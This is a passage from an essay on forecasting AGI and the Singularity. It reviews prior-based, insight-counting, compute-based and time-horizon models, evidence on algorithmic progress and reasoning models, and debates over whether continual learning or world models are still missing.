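Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the classic tool for such problems, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Counting from 1956, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it would also have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Those expectations are too optimistic for a hugely ambitious research project, and the same optimism inflates the 20% estimate.

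So Davidson lowers the starting point. In the simplest version, if the chance in the first year was 1/N, then after n failures it is

1/(N + n).

Davidson gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country where it hasn't rained for ten days. If the traveller first put the chance of rain each day at 1/2, the estimate drops to 1/12. If the first estimate was 1/50, it drops only to 1/60, because a traveller with that estimate would have expected ten dry days.

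The forecast now depends on the chance assigned to the first year of research. To estimate it, Davidson compared AGI with several kinds of achievement, including 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build. These took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so the sample makes such projects look easier than they are. Davidson considers all the comparisons fairly weak and settles on about 1/300, though he treats anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 as reasonable. Starting from 1/300, 64 years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Moving the start of serious research from 1956 to 2000 raises that figure by less than one percentage point.

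Counting effort instead of years makes a bigger difference. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8% if a trial is a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% if a trial is a given percentage increase in the computation used to train the largest systems. Both quantities were growing so fast that a decade contained many more trials than before. Davidson's overall estimate, which also reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

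A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials needn't be real, because they are a way to produce a curve for how long AGI might take, and one can judge that curve directly. This is reasonable, but it makes the result seem to depend more on Davidson's judgment and less on past failures to develop AGI.

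Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs several steps in succession. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, because somebody in isolation doesn't know how many steps researchers have already completed, and only one may be left. The narrower range for three breakthroughs in the table above therefore applies only if the forecaster knows that three are still missing.

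According to the report, decades without AGI are only weak evidence that it is still far off. A forecaster can put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they believed from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

But the method excludes all evidence of how close AI has come. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term odds too high, since the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Now it makes them too low. With six more years counted as failures, the calendar-year version gives AGI a 1/370 chance of arriving next year and a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036, down from 4%. In those six years, AI went from making mistakes in three-digit multiplication to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

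### When nobody knows how many ideas are missing

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to include evidence of progress by counting the major insights in the history of AI. It assumed that AGI requires a certain total number of insights and that more computing power can't replace the missing ones, which makes each of them a requirement in the sense used above.

According to a review of forecasting models by the research group Epoch AI, the calculation combines a probability distribution for the share of necessary insights already found with an estimate of the pace of discovery. The pace comes from a straight line fitted to the insights since 1945 that were at least as important as the LSTM, a 1990s network design that helped programs remember earlier parts of a text.

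The forecast depends almost entirely on the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found, which can't be determined from a list of those insights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that researchers have found 160 insights at a rate of two a year. If that is 80% of the total, 40 are missing and AGI is 20 years away. If it is 10%, 1,440 are missing and AGI is 720 years away.

The Median Group used a distribution with a long tail, which allows for the possibility that researchers have found only a tiny share of the steps needed. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2050, a 15% chance by 2100, and a median beyond the year 3000. The median is so late because nobody knows how many steps are missing. If everyone agreed that 40 were missing, averaging would make the forecast fairly narrow, just as it narrowed the range for three breakthroughs.

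The straight line is also doubtful. Epoch AI points out that it is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, and too pessimistic if a larger field finds them faster. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% and Davidson's 28%. Those weights are opinions, since none of the models had a track record. Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of independent validation among the field's main weaknesses.

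### If the software comes last

Forecasting the Singularity takes more than a date for the missing idea, because the idea's effect depends on what else is ready when it arrives. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular argument that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because computers as powerful as the brain would be cheap within several decades and the software would follow within two more decades.

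The second step is doubtful. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk the two gave, notes that since 1970 computers had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg's explanation is that the necessary inventions are rare and have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten years, because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

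If so, the hazard rate rises more slowly than the number of researchers. Trammell (2026) gives another reason in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that doubles its workers and machines can at least double its output, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams can make the same one. If quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the hazard rate, an average wait of 50 years falls to 25 instead of 12.5. Trammell's point applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones.

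Shulman and Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect a late and very sudden Singularity, while optimists should expect an early and more gradual one. Suppose that a computer able to run a human-level AI becomes affordable in 2030, and that the price of computation halves every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, its owners can afford one copy, and further growth has to wait for better hardware. If the software is ready only in 2050, the same money buys about a thousand copies on the first day. Sandberg calls this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. He found it hard to argue coherently for a Singularity that is both late and smooth.

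Training a language model takes vastly more computation than running one copy, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI can immediately run a great many copies. An early Singularity might therefore be less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg thought. Their argument about a late Singularity still holds. A required idea that arrives twenty years late may therefore delay the Singularity by less than twenty years, because less remains to be done afterwards.

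### Forecasting computation instead of ideas

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it, rather than counting ideas. A transformative AI is one that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One estimate of the computation required is based on what a brain performs over a human lifetime, and another on all the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain. The report's estimates run from about 10²⁴ to about 10⁵² operations. What people can afford depends on the price of computation, their willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress, which is the fall in the computation needed for a given level of performance as methods improve.

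GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If affordable computation, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold every three years, an AI that needs 10²⁴ operations becomes possible in 2023 and one that needs 10⁵² in 2107. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra weighted the different estimates of the computation required and arrived at a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

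Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with an imaginary argument against Moravec's forecast of AI by about 2010. He objected that machines don't use resources the way brains do. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers can draw 20 watts. How much computation AGI needs depends on the method, and nobody can know the amount until somebody has a method that works, which may not exist yet. He thought people could predict that AGI would come eventually but almost never when, at least until it was about two years away.

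Moravec's own record helps Yudkowsky's case. By 1999, Moravec had moved his predicted date from 2010 to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Defenders of Cotra's report replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken its purpose. They said it was meant to give a date by which brute force would probably be enough to produce AGI, and that it didn't assume today's methods would do so. On this reading, a new paradigm could only make AGI arrive sooner, so 2052 is a soft upper bound.

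Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, and his answer amounts to conservation of expected evidence. If new paradigms will predictably let AGI run on less computation than the estimate assumes, then the estimated date is predictably too late, and the forecaster should move the median earlier now. This seems right, but it doesn't invalidate the approach, because a forecaster can estimate the size of the correction. If available computation grows tenfold every three years, a new method that needs a thousandth of the computation brings the date forward by nine years. The correction is much larger if that growth slows, because each tenfold increase then takes longer.

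The upper bound also holds only if computation alone is enough to produce AGI. If AGI requires an idea that no amount of computation can replace, it could arrive long after the date in the report. Cotra left roughly a 20% chance that it would arrive after 2100 or never. Whether that was too high or too low depends on what AGI requires, which is still disputed.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In February 2026 Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found the report's premises impressively accurate but its conclusion about twenty years too late. Much of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected better methods to halve the computation needed for training every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of 16 over a decade, whereas halving every eight months, which is closer to later estimates for language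 models, reduces it by a factor of about 33,000.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date was too late and that better methods were the reason, but less right about how those methods would come. Cotra's framework already had an input for better methods, and a larger value would have corrected most of the error without anyone foreseeing a new paradigm. The resulting forecast might have been hard to publish, though. A forecaster whose model gave a date around 2030 in the year GPT-3 came out would have been strongly tempted to adjust some other input until the answer looked respectable.

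## Have new methods in AI changed the pace of progress?

AI methods improved faster than Cotra's forecast assumed. The improvement could have come from a few big ideas or many small ones, which matters for judging whether another big idea would bring the Singularity closer.

Progress can follow one of three paths after a new method appears. It may continue at the old pace, because that pace already depended on a supply of such ideas. It may jump ahead and then return to the old pace, which saves a fixed amount of time. Or it may speed up, which saves more time the longer the faster trend lasts. If a method doubles the pace, each year of the faster trend saves another year.

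### Deep learning

A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and deep learning means training networks with many layers. Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but their networks were usually too small to beat programs that experts designed by hand.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%, a drop that would have taken about four years at the previous year's pace. Over the next three contests the rate fell to 11.7%, 6.7% and 3.6%.

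So image recognition improved suddenly, then kept improving faster than before. The size of the jump is uncertain because the baseline is a single year's improvement. The new method doesn't fully explain the faster progress that followed, because AlexNet's victory also brought many researchers and a great deal of money into the field.

Later improvements also reduced the computation the method needed. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the computation, according to earlier work cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

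### The transformer and the scaling of language models

Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The summary tends to lose details from early in a long passage. Training is also slow, because the computer can't process a word until it has finished the one before.

A transformer compares each word directly with the earlier words and learns which of them matter. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the model can connect "it" to "trophy" without going through the words in between. During training, it can process every word in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips because they do thousands of small calculations in parallel.

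The next change was mostly in size. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion and used much the same design. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. This encouraged companies to pay for large models, because they could estimate how good a model would be before training it.

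In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, as computation increases, the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. This corrected an important error by Kaplan's team, who had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one with 280 billion that had used about as much computation.

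### Computation or ideas?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. They gathered 230 language models, of which 103 were transformers and most of the rest were recurrent networks. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its size, training data and date. If a later model does better than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to better methods.

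By one estimate, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computation that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. In factors of ten, ideas contributed a little over four and added computation seven, so ideas account for just under 40% of the total.

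The transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, or 20% of all the gains from better methods on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after its release. On this evidence, most of the progress came from other improvements.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for those other improvements but couldn't find nearly enough of them. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor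 of 7.9. Counting published estimates for improvements that the team didn't test, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

Most of the missing gains appeared when the team trained larger models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage grows because its error falls faster as computation increases. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two designs start with the same error at the same amount of computation, so a comparison at that point shows no difference. Each halving of the error then takes 100 times as much computation with the old design but only ten times as much with the new one. After one halving, the new design needs a tenth as much computation as the old, and after three, a thousandth.

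Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amounts of computation that developers actually used. They put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 and 352-fold for 2023. Here is how their total for 2023 breaks down, with shares calculated on a logarithmic scale:

| Source of the gain | Saving in computation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
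| Chinchilla's balance of network size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times the total. Part of the gap may come from an error in the 22,000. Later models in the historical record tended to use more computation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of newer methods from that of more computation, and one analysis the team cites suggests that the figure is about ten times too high. But the 352 is an extrapolation too. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the answer a lot. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have spent on transformers.

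If the result is even roughly right, the smooth trend in algorithmic progress came mostly from two ideas whose benefits grew with computing power. In the paper's example, a series of ever larger transformers of a recent type appears to improve in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. But the same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the rate of improvement is zero. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue for years after the last new idea, as long as computing power keeps growing. This also means that no single split between computation and ideas is correct, since much of the gain needed both.

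### METR's time horizons

Predicting text cheaply is not the same as doing useful work. The best-known measure of the latter comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. It calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

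1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

A model's time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything that an employee does in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times are those of somebody new to the project. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but among tasks of around that length, it succeeded every time on about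 a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of that period was the era of scaling, when companies made language models larger. Scaling kept progress close to a steady exponential, and no single model caused a lasting change of pace.

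The more recent models have improved faster. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for one that doubles every seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, no faster than the January figures for models since 2024. The series therefore shows one change of pace, around 2024,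 and no clear sign of another.

The pace at which time horizons are growing is more certain than the horizons themselves. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) made a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%, because overestimating every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would distort the growth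 rate as well.

### Reasoning models

The change of pace roughly coincided with a new kind of model. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the working that led to correct answers. Over many problems the model learns to try several approaches, check its steps and go back when something fails. Ordinary language models learn mainly by imitating text, so they get much less of this practice.

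Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a break in trend: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own capabilities index, a mathematics measure, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks to put models on a single scale.

Combining tests is difficult because not every model has taken every test, and some tests are harder than others. For its mathematics measure, Epoch AI assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

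1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola (the shape of von Foerster's population curve), to the results up to a certain date. It checked how well each predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Across the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics measure, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, but WeirdML showed no break.

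This is the best evidence that a new method in AI has changed the pace of progress as well as causing a jump. It doesn't establish the exact shape of the change, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines.

### Rival explanations for the faster trend

The choice of tasks explains some of the acceleration. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 26 models and finds that, for AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Models could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023, so the models that followed passed through this easier range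 just when the trend seemed to speed up.

That can't explain the growth afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already past the easy stretch, had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) found that the next few models stayed on the fast trend too.

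A more serious doubt is whether the acceleration extends beyond tasks that a computer can score. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and the three measures in which Epoch AI found a break consist largely of them. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from inside companies, both at 80% reliability. The projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, though four months is a short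 time to measure a trend.

More spending is a weaker explanation for the change of slope. Companies were already increasing the computation for notable models about fourfold a year, and steady growth in computation should produce a steady trend. But they changed how they used it. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total budgets. If it takes 1% of the budget and grows tenfold a year, it takes 10% after one year and would need the whole original budget after two. Any acceleration from this expansion should fade once reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget. Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that large increases in reinforcement learning had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

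AI's help with research came too late to explain a break in 2024. Figures in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, imply that Anthropic's employees estimated in about September 2025 that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast. People tend to overestimate such effects, and coding is only part of research, so AI could hardly have doubled the pace of progress a year earlier. By April 2026 the employees' estimate had risen to 4 times, so AI's help may have become one reason the fast trend has lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was by then speeding up the company's research.

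Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if AI didn't cause the recent acceleration, progress must have become easier for some other reason, such as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems the more likely cause for 2024 and most of 2025. It roughly doubled the pace of progress on tasks with checkable answers, partly because companies could spend more on it.

### The calendar time a method saves

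A saving in computation translates into years here just as it did for Cotra's forecast. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, a method that saves a factor of G is worth

ln G / ln 4.1 years.

| Method | Saving in computation | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, by Ho and colleagues' estimate | 7-fold | 1.4 years |
| Transformer in 2017, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate | 77-fold | 3.1 years |
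| Transformer in 2023, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate | 352-fold | 4.2 years |
| Chinchilla's balance in 2023 | 3.7-fold | 0.9 years |
| Reasoning models | 10-fold | 1.6 years |

The figure for reasoning models rests on an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, and it slightly overstates the models' advantage because they also cost more to run. METR's series gives a similar answer using a different method. The horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027, so the faster trend has saved about 13 months so far. If that trend continues, it will save roughly another 11 months every year. These estimates are rough because the tasks changed, and they apply only to the kind of work that METR tests.

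These numbers compare having a method with never having it, so they overstate the benefit of a discovery that another team would soon have made. Researchers were already adding attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to recurrent networks in 2014, and another team would probably have built something like the transformer within a few years. But companies might not have increased their budgets fourfold a year for models as weak as large LSTMs, in which case the transformer saved more time than the table shows.

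Nobody can make the same calculation for deep learning, because the older programs didn't improve much with more computation. The method also depended on data and hardware that came later. Researchers popularised the standard way of training neural networks in 1986, but it was another 26 years before a network, trained on chips built for video games, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

Reinforcement learning was delayed for a different reason. It can only strengthen reasoning that leads to a correct answer, so the model has to succeed occasionally before the training starts. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts learns from it quickly, while one that succeeds once in a million learns almost nothing. Large language models were the first general-purpose systems to solve hard problems often enough to learn this way.

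An idea that helps only at a large scale is also hard to recognise, because researchers usually try ideas on small models first. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method could even do worse than its alternatives on small models and still do better on large enough ones. Expensive computation can therefore delay the discovery of a new method as well as its use. Somebody may already have published the next important method and abandoned it after a disappointing small experiment.

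## Does superhuman intelligence still require a new paradigm?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models since 2024, but researchers disagree about whether it can make them superhuman. Some expect present methods, with more computation and steady refinement, to produce AI that beats top experts at everything. Others name an ability they think these methods can't produce. A few think somebody could discover a far more efficient method at any time, whether or not present methods would be enough. More evidence may not settle the matter soon. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

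### The case that nothing is missing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote down an early version of this view in 2017 and calls it the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. It holds that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors: how much computation and data a developer uses, how varied the data are, how long training lasts, and whether the training has a goal that keeps working at larger scales. Predicting text and solving problems with checkable answers are two such goals. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed this. He was about 90% confident that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take one to three.

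The best evidence for Amodei's view is how many supposed obstacles have disappeared. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued, for example, that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody bothers to write this down. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. But obstacles would also keep disappearing if one essential ability were missing and all the others were easy to acquire, so this record can't show that the remaining obstacles will disappear too.

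Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, needs a weaker assumption than Amodei does. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he and others published in 2025, AI systems discover new ways to remember and reason on the way to superintelligence, so present methods only have to produce a good enough AI researcher. Someone who believes this can agree that a new paradigm is required and still expect superintelligence within a few years.

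### Learning after training

The ability critics name most often is continual learning. A language model learns while its developers train it and then stops. As Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains, anything a user tells the model goes into a temporary window of text, which disappears when the conversation ends. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, stay the same. An employee is usually much better at a job after six months, but the model has only the notes somebody kept for it.

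Developers can't simply leave training on, because the same weights hold everything the model knows. Each correction that helps with a new document slightly changes the model's answers on other subjects. A model that keeps learning about one company's accounts may get worse at chemistry, or stop refusing dangerous requests. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Mixing old material with the new reduces the interference, but doing that separately for every user would be expensive.

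According to 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that besides a longer context window, AI agents need memory, a way to consolidate it, and protection against forgetting. Consolidation turns temporary memories into lasting knowledge, as the brain seems to do during sleep.

Models in 2026 partly get around the problem by writing notes to files and searching them later, which can support very large projects. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than a model can keep in view at once, so Claude must have relied on stored results. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words. A person can write down a client's address much more easily than a sense of which of the client's complaints are serious.

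Amodei suggested in February that models might do most jobs without continual learning, and that companies might solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. Patel has been more worried about it. In June 2025 he expected AI to take until about 2032 to learn on the job as easily as a person. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

In August, Globes also reported rumours that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded by Ilya Sutskever, had built a model that updates its weights as it reads. The technical claims came from unnamed experts, and Sutskever had said nothing, so the report is very weak evidence that anybody has solved the problem.

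### How much a child learns from

Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the missing ability is more basic. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said that another student, who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, will probably have the better career.

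A child hears fewer than 100 million words by their early teens, while developers train large language models on more than ten trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. Evolution gives the child a head start. By Kurzweil's estimate, the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes, so that head start can't include much knowledge, but it could include a better way of learning.

In one sense, models already learn from very few examples. If a user invents a notation and shows a model three lines of it, the model can usually write the fourth. Models do this less reliably when the new material is unlike anything in their training data. Unfamiliar video games are a good test, because a person can pick up most of them in an hour or two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online shop with tens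 of thousands of games. The prediction implies that AI couldn't do so in November 2026.

LeCun also uses the example of a child, but draws a different conclusion. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes a talk in July in which LeCun argued that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he has worked out the numbers:

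1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. The optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second.
3. The child has therefore taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

Sutskever thinks children learn from much less data than models do, while LeCun thinks children get plenty of data, and of a better kind. The difference matters because developers can train models on more video, but extra data of any kind won't close the gap if people have a better way of learning. Children born blind are evidence against LeCun's view, since they receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and still grow up with ordinary intelligence. The number of bytes also overstates how much there is to learn, because each moment of sight is nearly identical to the one before.

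### World models

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build "world models", systems that predict how an action will change the physical world. According to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he argued in Seoul in October 2026 that these models would bring the next breakthrough in AI.

LeCun favours a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. A program that predicts every pixel of a video wastes most of its computation on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design instead converts each scene into a short numerical summary and predicts only the next summary. To plan, the system predicts the summary that would follow from each of many possible actions, then chooses the action that brings it closest to the goal. In June 2025 Meta published a model of this kind, trained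 on more than a million hours of video. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control robot arms to move simple objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, though these tasks are much simpler than running a kitchen.

LeCun said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household jobs that a ten-year-old can do without training. Erdil seems to agree about the present, but he expects that next year AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

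LeCun is probably right that robots need more than current AI, but that may have little effect on when the Singularity arrives. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. AI research consists largely of those two activities, so a superhuman AI researcher might not need a world model, even if a machine that can do every job would need one.

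### Asking good questions

Hassabis thinks the next hurdle for AI is to ask questions rather than answer harder ones. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

This describes the goal well but is a flawed test. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model. If the model failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked originality or had too little training data.

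The achievements of 2026 don't settle whether AI has this ability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is extraordinary problem-solving, but Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. The useless tests that models designed for METR suggest a weakness, since designing a test requires a sense of what is worth measuring. Reinforcement learning may improve this kind of judgment too, but the feedback is slow and expensive, because it can take years to learn whether a research question was a good one, while a computer can check a proof in hours.

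### What AI researchers said in 2025

In the only large survey on this question, 76% of the researchers who responded said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, published the results in March 2025 in a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

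Twenty-four experienced researchers prepared the wider report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses they found in AI systems, which struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continually, and had no equivalent of a person's memory for past events. The systems were also poor at reasoning about cause and effect and dealing with the physical world.

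The headline of that article goes further than the survey, in which respondents judged all current approaches, not only language models. The survey question also gives no date and doesn't explain whether adding a new kind of training to an old design counts as scaling up a current approach. Respondents who expected AGI in 2029 after one more good idea could have given the same answer as those who expected it in 2100.

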